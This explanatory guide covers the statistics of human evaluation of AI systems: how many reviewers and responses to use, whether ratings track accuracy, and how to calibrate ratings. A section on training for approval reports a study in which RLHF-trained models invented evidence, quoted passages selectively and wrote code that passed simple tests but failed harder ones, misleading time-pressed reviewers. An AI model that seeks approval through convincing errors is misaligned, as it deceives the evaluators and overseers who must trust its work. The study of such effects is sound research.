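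Suppose the variances are 0.50 for responses, 0.10 for reviewers and 0.40 for the residual. With 100 responses and one reviewer, they contribute 0.005, 0.10 and 0.004 to the variance of the mean score. The total is 0.109, so the standard error is its square root, 0.33. Scoring 1,000 responses shrinks the first and last terms to almost nothing, but the standard error only falls to 0.32 because the same reviewer's severity affects every score. If five reviewers each score the same 100 responses instead, it falls to 0.16.

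The formula also works when reviewers split the responses evenly, if k is still the total number of reviewers and the last term is divided by the total number of ratings.

| Responses | Reviewers | Ratings per response | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 0.16 |
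| 500 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.15 |

Five reviewers who each score a different set of 20 responses give a result almost as precise as five who all score the same 100, with 100 ratings instead of 500. In this example, the number of reviewers matters much more than the number of ratings per response. With ten reviewers, the standard error can't fall below 0.10, however many responses they score.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) proved an upper limit on the error of reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. If the same raters judge more examples, this limit approaches a fixed value above zero. For a given number of examples, the limit is lowest when a different rater judges each one.

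An analyst with 100 scores from one reviewer would normally divide the scores' standard deviation by the square root of 100, which gives a standard error of 0.095 here instead of 0.33 because it leaves out the reviewer's contribution to the error. The smaller figure is correct if the team only wants to know how this reviewer would score the system on average. In generalizability theory, such a reviewer is called fixed, while reviewers who stand in for others the team could have hired are called random. The same distinction applies to model judges, and Kishore advises researchers to state which claim they are making.

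### What cancels when two systems share reviewers

Comparing two systems takes fewer reviewers and responses than scoring one system on its own, because reviewers' severity cancels out if the same people score both. If both systems answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions cancels out too.

A reviewer's preference for one system does not average out as they rate more responses. Someone who dislikes bullet points will mark down a chatbot that uses them in every answer, however many answers they read. Statisticians call this reviewer-by-system interaction. The ratings in *Too Late to Prune* showed something like it, since one doctoral researcher saw hardly any benefit from early access to AI while the other three reviewers saw a clear benefit.

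Suppose that 0.08 of the reviewer variance of 0.10 comes from general severity and 0.02 from reactions to the particular system. The 0.08 cancels out of the comparison because a reviewer's general severity affects both systems equally. The 0.02 counts once for each system, so reviewers' personal gaps between the two systems have a variance of 0.04. The errors in the table are for systems that answered different questions, and using the same questions for both would reduce them further.

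| Plan | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| A different reviewer for each system, 100 responses from each | 0.47 |
| One reviewer for both, 100 responses from each | 0.24 |
| One reviewer for both, 1,000 responses from each | 0.20 |
| Five reviewers, who all score 100 responses from each | 0.14 |
| Five reviewers, who each score a different 20 from each | 0.16 |

Sharing one reviewer halves the error. Without any personal preferences it would have fallen to 0.13, and further responses would have kept reducing it.

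Ignoring these preferences can produce many false discoveries. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems, with workers whose preferences varied as much as in the real data. When three workers scored all the summaries of 100 articles, standard significance tests found a difference in about 40% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%. With 60 workers, the rate was still about three percentage points too high. Readers usually can't check for this problem, because only 26 of the 95 human evaluations that Steen and Markert surveyed fully described who had scored what.

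### More responses, or more ratings of each?

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more responses or on more ratings of each response. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends more responses. In this Google study, professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 English documents by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese. Each of these counts includes a human translation as one system. Three translators marked each translation, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. A formula converted the errors into scores.

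Riley and colleagues then drew subsets of these ratings to imitate smaller studies. They measured how often all the significant differences between systems in one simulated study pointed the same way in another. Rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document helped even more, roughly doubling the stability for German compared with assigning translations without that rule.

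The standard error formula predicts the first result. Both plans used the same pool of translators and the same number of ratings, so only the response term changes, and it doubles when the number of documents halves. Steen and Markert also found that, for the same money, one crowd worker rating per summary was at least as good as three, and usually better.

Riley and colleagues warn that their conclusions apply to rankings by experts and may not hold for other tasks. Every simulated study also drew on the same six or seven translators, so the results don't show how much a ranking would change with different translators.

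In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend larger samples, and particularly more reviewers per item. They found that the most common design at a major language technology conference in 2019 was three reviewers and 100 items. In their simulations, this design was usually too small to detect a difference of less than a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a 1 to 5 scale. But every simulated reviewer scored every item, so adding ratings per item also meant adding reviewers and increasing the total number of ratings. The results support hiring more reviewers, but don't show that those reviewers should all score the same items.

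### When the ratings are the answer key

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) favour more ratings per item, but they estimate something different from Riley and colleagues' study. Riley and colleagues' translators judged the systems' own output. In the other two studies, models predict how people would rate an item, such as how toxic an online comment is, and those predictions are checked against human ratings, which are an unreliable standard when each item has only a few.

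Suppose people's ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point. Model A always predicts the true average rating, and model B predicts 0.3 too high. If the key contains one rating per comment, A appears to be wrong by 0.80 points on average and B by 0.83, because noise in the key accounts for most of both errors. With 25 ratings per comment, the figures are 0.16 and 0.31. The gap between the models, calculated before rounding, grows from 0.04 to 0.15. If the total number of ratings is fixed, the key then covers 25 times fewer comments, but in this example the larger gap slightly more than makes up for that. By contrast, when a team averages reviewers' scores for a chatbot, the noise in single ratings mostly cancels over many responses, because it pushes the average up as often as down.

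Homan and colleagues simulated ratings that resembled real datasets and compared an ideal model with a slightly worse one. When they measured the average distance between a model's ratings and people's, adding ratings per item gave stronger evidence than adding items, even up to 100 ratings per item. A test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total, to find a significant difference. But when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more. A slight change in the human average often leaves the same model ahead, so extra ratings help less.

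*Forest vs Tree* extends this work to categorical ratings. Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item. For one size of gap between the models, the table shows the smallest budget that produced a significant difference and the number of ratings per item that gave the strongest evidence at that budget. Accuracy means matching the most common human answer, and total variation compares the full distribution of answers.

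| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

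*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary by two members of the team, recommends more items for matching a majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. It also says that the usual one to five raters per item is often not enough. The table supports the first recommendation well, with one exception in the last row. It doesn't support the second for accuracy, where one or two ratings per item did best on four of the five rows.

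The high numbers of ratings per item for total variation also call for some caution. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per item covers one tweet. So few items could work in the simulation because the worse model was a degraded copy of the better one on every item. Real chatbots usually fail on only some kinds of question, so a team with eight questions could easily miss the failures. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were human ratings, so increasing the number of ratings per item averaged out the models' randomness as well as people's disagreement. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the results by collecting new ratings.

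### Keeping track of who gave each rating

Both of these studies treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In one set of simulations, they drew one group of raters for all the conversations. In the other, they drew new raters for each conversation, which hides how one person's ratings resemble each other.

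With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis kept track of which rater gave each rating and 0.019 when it did not. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually call results below 0.05 significant.) For a smaller gap between the models, the analysis that ignored rater identity found a significant difference with 25,000 ratings, while the one that tracked it found none even with 50,000.

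They also used ratings of toxic comments, which crowd workers had scored in batches of 20. Taking the batches into account increased the smallest sufficient budget from 500 to 2,500 ratings on four of the eight metrics, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 on three others. The earlier budget of about 1,000 ratings therefore looks too low for teams whose reviewers each score many items, which is how most teams work.

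On the safety ratings, the best number of ratings per conversation for one distance metric rose from 40 to 100 when the raters were kept together. Each simulated rater scored every conversation, so 100 ratings per conversation also meant 100 raters instead of 40, and the increase isn't evidence for repeated ratings in themselves.

### Planning a study

The number of reviewers and responses a team needs depends on what it wants to estimate. To compare two chatbots' average scores, it should use many questions, mostly with one reviewer per question, and have the same reviewers rate both chatbots. To report one chatbot's average as an absolute figure, it needs more reviewers, because their severity doesn't cancel out as it does in a comparison. To decide whether a particular reply can go to a customer, it needs several ratings of that reply, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number. If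 the ratings will be an answer key for testing a model judge, the team should collect several ratings per item, and more if it wants the judge to reproduce the spread of human opinion.

Next comes a pilot in which every reviewer scores the same responses. The team can estimate the components from an analysis of variance, which statistics software reports as a "mean square" (MS) for each source:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{response}}=\frac{MS_{\text{response}}-MS_{\text{residual}}}{k}\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{reviewer}}=\frac{MS_{\text{reviewer}}-MS_{\text{residual}}}{n}$$

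The residual variance is MS_residual. With five reviewers and 40 responses, mean squares of 2.9 for responses, 4.4 for reviewers and 0.4 for the residual give the variances of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 used above. If some ratings are missing, a mixed model can estimate the same components together. When Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001. Both methods treat the points on the scale as equally spaced, so Kishore recommends checking the results with an ordinal model when scores cluster at one end of the scale.

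The estimate for reviewers is the least certain because a pilot has so few of them. In this example, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.90. Ten reviewers scoring 20 responses each would also produce 200 ratings but would narrow the interval to roughly 0.04 to 0.38. A pilot should therefore have as many reviewers as the team can find, even if each scores only a few responses. It should also include both systems, so the analyst can estimate how much the gap between them varies from reviewer to reviewer.

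The team then decides how small a difference it needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, it needs a standard error no larger than the difference divided by 2.8, which is 0.107 for a difference of 0.3 points. The table uses the variances from the earlier comparison and assumes that each reviewer scores a separate share of both systems' responses. The last column also assumes that recruiting and training a reviewer costs as much as 100 ratings.

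| Reviewers | Responses needed from each system | Total cost, in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough | – |
| 5 | 520 | 1,540 |
| 7 | 310 | 1,320 |
| 10 | 240 | 1,480 |
| 20 | 190 | 2,380 |

Seven reviewers is the cheapest plan here, and three could never detect the difference reliably. The calculation is slightly optimistic for small groups because the analyst has to estimate the variation between reviewers from only a few people, so an eighth or ninth reviewer would be sensible. Comparing systems of similar quality takes far more responses. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that the chance of detecting a small difference between summarisation systems is about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500.

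One rating per response is the most efficient plan for comparing averages, but a team needs some overlap to check whether a reviewer has become harsher and whether the pilot's estimates still hold. It could give perhaps a tenth of the responses to several reviewers and re-estimate the variance components partway through. If the gap between the systems varies more from reviewer to reviewer than it did in the pilot, the team should spend the rest of the budget on additional reviewers, because more ratings from the existing ones won't reduce that part of the error.

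## Do ratings track accuracy?

More reviewers and more responses make an average rating more precise, but they don't show whether highly rated responses are correct. That requires checking the same responses against an answer key, tests or verified facts. Researchers who have done this usually find some link between ratings and accuracy, but its strength varies a great deal with what the reviewers know, how long they have and how visible the mistakes are.

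### Assertive wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) was an early test of whether tone affects the mistakes people notice. The researchers had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and give how-to instructions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some responses, and cautious and unsure in others. Crowd workers marked each response for specific kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 responses for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rate.

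The crowd workers missed many factual errors and many places where a response misrepresented the material in the request. They reported these errors less often than the researchers did, by 5 to 8 percentage points in cautious responses, 11 to 16 points when the model had no instruction about tone, and 17 to 22 points when it was told to sound assertive.

Tone could even make the more accurate style of response seem less accurate. The crowd workers found factual errors more often in cautious responses than in ordinary ones. The researchers found them less often in cautious responses, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

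In a related experiment, one group of crowd workers marked errors and another gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score by about 0.95 points, but a factual error lowered it by only about 0.35. The first group had spotted these errors, so an overall score can understate mistakes that are fairly easy to see.

The weak point of the study is that the researchers checked the responses themselves. They knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each response, so they may have looked harder for errors in the assertive ones and overstated the effect of tone.

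### Training for approval

If people approve of convincing mistakes, training a model to win their approval may make it more convincing but no more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people score highly, usually by using a second model to predict those scores.

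In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers were native English speakers experienced in this kind of reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, the model wrote short programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

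| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

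The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random. On the programming task, two students' verdicts correlated at 0.63, while a student's verdict correlated at 0.49 with whether the program passed the full set of tests.

The reviewers' comments show which errors they missed. After training, the reading model invented evidence more plausibly, quoted the passage selectively and stuck to one line of argument. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five simple tests a student typically tried, but failed on harder inputs.

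In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found a problem that weakened part of this result. As they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training software had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and its main way to earn a reward was to be persuasive.

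Chandna and colleagues reran the second setting in the table with full passages and a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but training no longer made it worse. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the model and partly on the missing text. They also found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

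Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and its findings about reviewers still stand. Under time pressure, reviewers who were trying to judge correctly approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from the trained reading models. It is now much less clear how often ordinary training produces models like these. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can reward models for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

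### Medical advice

Studies of medical advice have produced quite different results, depending on where the mistakes came from. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to answer 150 questions that people had asked on an online health service. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). Based on these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and the other 44% as low accuracy.

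Members of the public then rated a selection of these answers, mixed with answers doctors had written for the health service. They didn't know who had written each answer. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones as about equal to the doctors'. They were also quite willing to follow the low-accuracy advice.

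Answers in the low-accuracy group were not always wrong, since an answer fell into that group if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The ratings also carried some information, since the high-accuracy answers stood out more clearly from the doctors' answers. But a hospital whose AI system matched its doctors on public ratings could not conclude that the system's advice was sound.

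People did much better in a later study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In it, 115 members of the public judged 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten contained accurate advice and five inaccurate advice. On average, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of the inaccurate advice. They also trusted the inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale.

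The results varied widely between complaints, which the averages don't show. Only 11% accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted it for a headache with disturbed vision, and another 23% were neutral. Most people have probably had heartburn or know someone who has, while few know what visual symptoms might mean.

The inaccurate advice in Denecke and Gabarron's study was probably easier to spot than most real mistakes, because they had asked an AI tool to write wrong answers. Shekar and colleagues instead used mistakes that a model had made without being asked to. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without asking a clinician.

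Tone had little effect in the chatbot study, which seems to conflict with the earlier crowd work experiment. Participants mostly thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. But the study was a weak test of tone because it had only three exchanges per complaint and didn't vary tone independently of accuracy and disclaimers. Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied tone and confirmed that readers noticed, so their evidence is stronger.

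Physicians can also misjudge whether an AI system is right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which ten physicians in Japan decided in each case whether to trust an AI system's diagnostic suggestions. They were right in 123 of 200 cases, or 61.5%. When they judged the system correctly, they reached the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Harder cases may have caused both kinds of mistake, so the whole gap can't be attributed to misjudging the system.

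### Why people approve wrong answers

Checking a response takes longer than reading it, so reviewers tend to rely on what they can judge at a glance. According to psychological research cited in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, people are more inclined to believe statements they find easy to understand. Current models write clearly even when they are wrong. In Shekar and colleagues' study, participants rated how well they understood each answer from 1 to 5. Low-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.56, high-accuracy AI answers 4.53 and doctors' answers 4.32, so clarity did not help readers identify the less accurate advice.

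*ConSiDERS* also looked at 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used Likert-style ratings to measure factual correctness and completeness. It recommends splitting a response into separate claims and checking each one. A study by Bologna and colleagues gives some support to this advice, since physicians agreed more closely about correctness when they judged single sentences.

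The halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences separate scores, can lead raters to report errors that aren't there as well as miss real ones. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers a response that the model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more harshly for factual errors and for contradicting itself. Their instructions were to judge facts without regard to the request, so a correct product description should have kept its accuracy score when shown under the wrong product. A model that often misunderstands questions may therefore be rated less accurate than it is.

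A longer answer can look more thorough but be less likely to be entirely correct. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' answers, and that people often judge them more complete or helpful. That judgement may well be fair, but more claims mean more chances for error. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 15 claims has a 37% chance. The reviewer also has three times as many claims to check. Length can't explain Shekar and colleagues' result, however, because their three groups of answers were of similar length.

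Reviewers in the reading task had too little time to check properly. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. They used nearly all of their time both before and after the model was trained, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The programming students' checks were also limited. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the answer key used an average of 34 per problem. They also looked for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of those.

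Omissions may be the hardest faults to notice, because nothing in the text looks wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives sensible advice about heartburn but doesn't mention that pain spreading to the arm or jaw needs emergency help. Every sentence is true, and a reader who doesn't know the warning signs has no reason to mark it down. None of these experiments tested how many reviewers notice when information is deliberately removed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Checking for each expected fact, as Husain suggests, would catch most omissions of this kind.

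### What a reference answer adds

People who don't know a subject can't spot some mistakes in it. For example, a business leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. Under the simplified accounting treatment for low-value assets, its expense for 2023 is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the total cost. An answer that gave the $3,000 the business had paid by December would look sensible to most people.

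This question comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. Six language models then answered these questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test set. The resulting dataset, VERDICTS, has three human verdicts on each of the 1,200 responses. The same professionals judged the responses to the finance questions. They had the worked answers and could look things up, but could not ask a chatbot, and they had to fail a response if any part of it was wrong.

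Even in these conditions, all three people agreed on whether a response was correct in only 54% of cases. In 14% of cases, there was no majority or the majority was unsure, and Krumdick and colleagues left these responses out of their analysis. VERDICTS doesn't include separate quality ratings, so it can't show how closely a 1 to 5 score would have followed these verdicts. It does show that correctness can be hard to settle, even for experts who have a reference answer and questions designed to have only one right answer.

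The reference answer also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much the reference answer matters for model judges. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with human experts (kappa) was 0.69 with a reference written by a person, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer correctly, using its own answer as the reference reduced its agreement with the experts from 0.86 to 0.16 when it had to pick the correct response from a pair. People may resist a wrong reference better than models do, but Krumdick and colleagues didn't test this.

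More time can improve reviewers' accuracy as much as a reference can. Wen and colleagues took the answer key for their reading questions from groups of three to five ordinary, careful readers who had no time limit. Reviewers with three minutes often got the same questions wrong.

### Code that passes its tests

The studies so far treat an answer key or a set of tests as the truth and measure how far people fall short of it. In software, people also catch faults that the tests miss.

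METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff read 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready for the project to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, two had other weaknesses such as hard-to-maintain code, and one had a fault in its main function.

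METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed. The original developers averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished. The staff who made these estimates had not written the original code, and METR calls the figures very rough.

METR (2026) used better-qualified reviewers. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark that scores patches by running tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

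The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so their verdicts were either inconsistent or stricter than those of the original reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24, but the maintainers would still not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

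Dividing by 68% is reasonable only if maintainers reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones and never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad patches, the adjusted figures overstate the models' performance. The maintainers also looked more consistent when a question allowed more than two answers. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their rejections were probably over details.

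The maintainers rejected some of the AI patches only for style or for breaking the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. But they rejected others because the patches broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. If the maintainers were right about those patches, their verdicts on them were more accurate than the tests.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27 problems, but accepted roughly a third to a half of the patches that had passed. The students in Wen and colleagues' study, by contrast, approved 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. The maintainers knew their projects well and the patches were usually short, while the students were judging unfamiliar puzzles under a time limit. The maintainers were also strict with all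 the patches, which would have reduced their approvals of bad code in any case.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a patch to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. Maintainers accepted only one of the patches that failed the tests, which suggests this was rare in METR's sample, but 27 problems are too few to give a precise rate.

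These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and the gap may well be smaller for current models. Even then, a test score and a maintainer's verdict would cover different faults, so a team needs both to know whether code is usable.

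### Emotional support and tone

Some ratings can't be checked against an answer key, and the nearest substitute is expert judgement. In *What Users Cannot See*, GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two clinically trained experts marked what each reply did, including whether it endorsed the writer's account of why something happened or who was to blame. If someone writes that a sister missed a birthday out of spite, a reply can sympathise with the hurt without agreeing that spite was the reason.

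Next, 94 American adults without clinical training judged the replies, with about three people rating each. By majority vote, they noticed 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. They were much better at noticing comfort, finding 86% of what the experts had marked. Their average helpfulness ratings were almost the same for the ordinary, friend and therapist replies (2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Yet in the full set of about 9,000 replies, two model judges labelled friend replies as agreeing with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies.

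The experts are a less reliable standard than a set of software tests. Their agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40 by weighted kappa, and the 60% detection rate has a confidence interval from 42% to 75%. Endorsing the writer's view isn't necessarily a fault either, because the writer may have been treated badly. The study didn't track whether these replies made people feel better or worse over time. It is good evidence that a helpfulness rating doesn't show whether a reply endorsed the writer's view, but not that the public was wrong about which replies were helpful.

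There is often no fact to check a tone rating against, but it can still mislead if it comes from the wrong people, such as engineers guessing how a worried parent would feel. A team that needs to assess both accuracy and tone should have someone score accuracy by checking the official guidance, and have the parents who will use the service score tone.

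## Can ratings be converted into an accuracy figure?

A team can turn ratings into an accuracy figure only if it checks some of the rated responses against verified answers. Converting the ratings to percentages isn't enough, because the calculation uses no information about which responses were correct. Dividing an average of 4.2 by the maximum of 5 gives 84%, but the same method would give 20% to a system that received only 1s. Stretching the scale so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100% turns 4.2 into 80%. In the earlier tax example, the mean rating was 4 out of 5 and half of the answers were wrong.

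### Checking a sample

To calibrate scores, a team first checks a random sample of the rated responses against verified answers and counts how many responses at each score were correct. In the made-up example below, a reviewer has rated 1,000 of a chatbot's answers and the team has checked 200 of them. The mean score is 4.2.

| Score | Answers checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
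| 5 | 100 | 94 | 94% |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| 3 | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Only 14 answers received the last two scores, so chance could easily have put those scores in the wrong order. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) handles this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting shares of correct answers that never fall as the score rises. If 2 of the 6 answers scored 1 had been correct, the method would have pooled them with the 2s and given both scores 4 out of 14, or 29%. The method assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right, which was false for the three reviewers in the tax example.

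The algebra is simpler with two groups, so from here on a 4 or 5 counts as a high score and anything lower as a low score. The reviewer gave high scores to 144 of the 160 correct answers (90%) and 16 of the 40 incorrect ones (40%). High scores therefore make up 160 of the 200, or 80%. This matches the system's accuracy only because the reviewer happened to give low scores to 16 correct answers and high scores to the same number of incorrect ones.

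*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. It made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the 24 mistakes moved the overall rate by only four percentage points.

### A less accurate system

The coincidence disappears when the same reviewer, with the same habits, rates a system that is only 50% accurate. The reviewer gives high scores to 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, or 65% of all answers. Accuracy has fallen by 30 points, but the share of high scores has fallen by only 15. If the reviewer uses the individual scores as before, the mean drops to 3.8, which the two simple conversions would turn into accuracy figures of 76% and 70%.

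Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the accuracy at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For this reviewer it is 80%. The share of high scores overstates the accuracy of systems below that level and understates the accuracy of systems above it. A system that was always wrong would still get high scores on 40% of its answers, and a perfect system would get them on 90%.

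The chance that a highly rated answer is correct also falls, from 90% to 69%. Of every 100 answers, 65 get high scores, and 45 of those are correct and 20 are wrong. Doctors know this effect from medical tests. The formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* implies that a positive result is less trustworthy when the disease is rarer, even if the test hasn't changed.

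So the team can't reuse its calibration table unchanged. For the first system, 90% of high-scoring answers and 40% of low-scoring ones were correct. Applying those figures to the new system gives an estimated accuracy of 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.40, or 72.5%, but its actual accuracy is 50%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had a remedy, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. If a is the share of correct answers that get a high score, b is the share of incorrect answers that get one, and h is the overall share of high scores, then

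$$h=a\times\text{accuracy}+b\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

and solving for accuracy gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{h-b}{a-b}$$

For the second system this gives (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 50%, which is correct. In medical terms, a is the test's sensitivity and 1 − b is its specificity.

The correction works here because it relies on how often the reviewer gives high scores to correct and incorrect answers, and those rates needn't change when a system simply makes more mistakes. It fails if the kind of mistake changes. Suppose the new system is still 50% accurate but its errors are more convincing, perhaps because it words them more assertively, and 60% of them get high scores instead of 40%. The share of high scores rises to 75%, and the same correction gives an accuracy of (0.75 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 70%.

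The team could not detect the problem from the ratings, because a system that really was 70% accurate and made the old kind of error would also have got high scores for 75% of its answers. The team can find out only by checking some of the new system's answers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a few verified outcomes with a large number of machine predictions. For averages it is the same as the difference estimator, an older tool from survey sampling. With the reviewer's scores in place of the machine's predictions, it works like this for the system with the convincing errors:

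1. The reviewer rates 1,000 answers, and the team picks 200 of them at random to check.
2. Among the 800 unchecked answers, 75% have high scores.
3. Among the 200 checked answers, 156 have high scores (78%) and 106 are correct (53%). The ratings are therefore 25 points too generous.
4. The team subtracts 25 from 75 and gets 50%.

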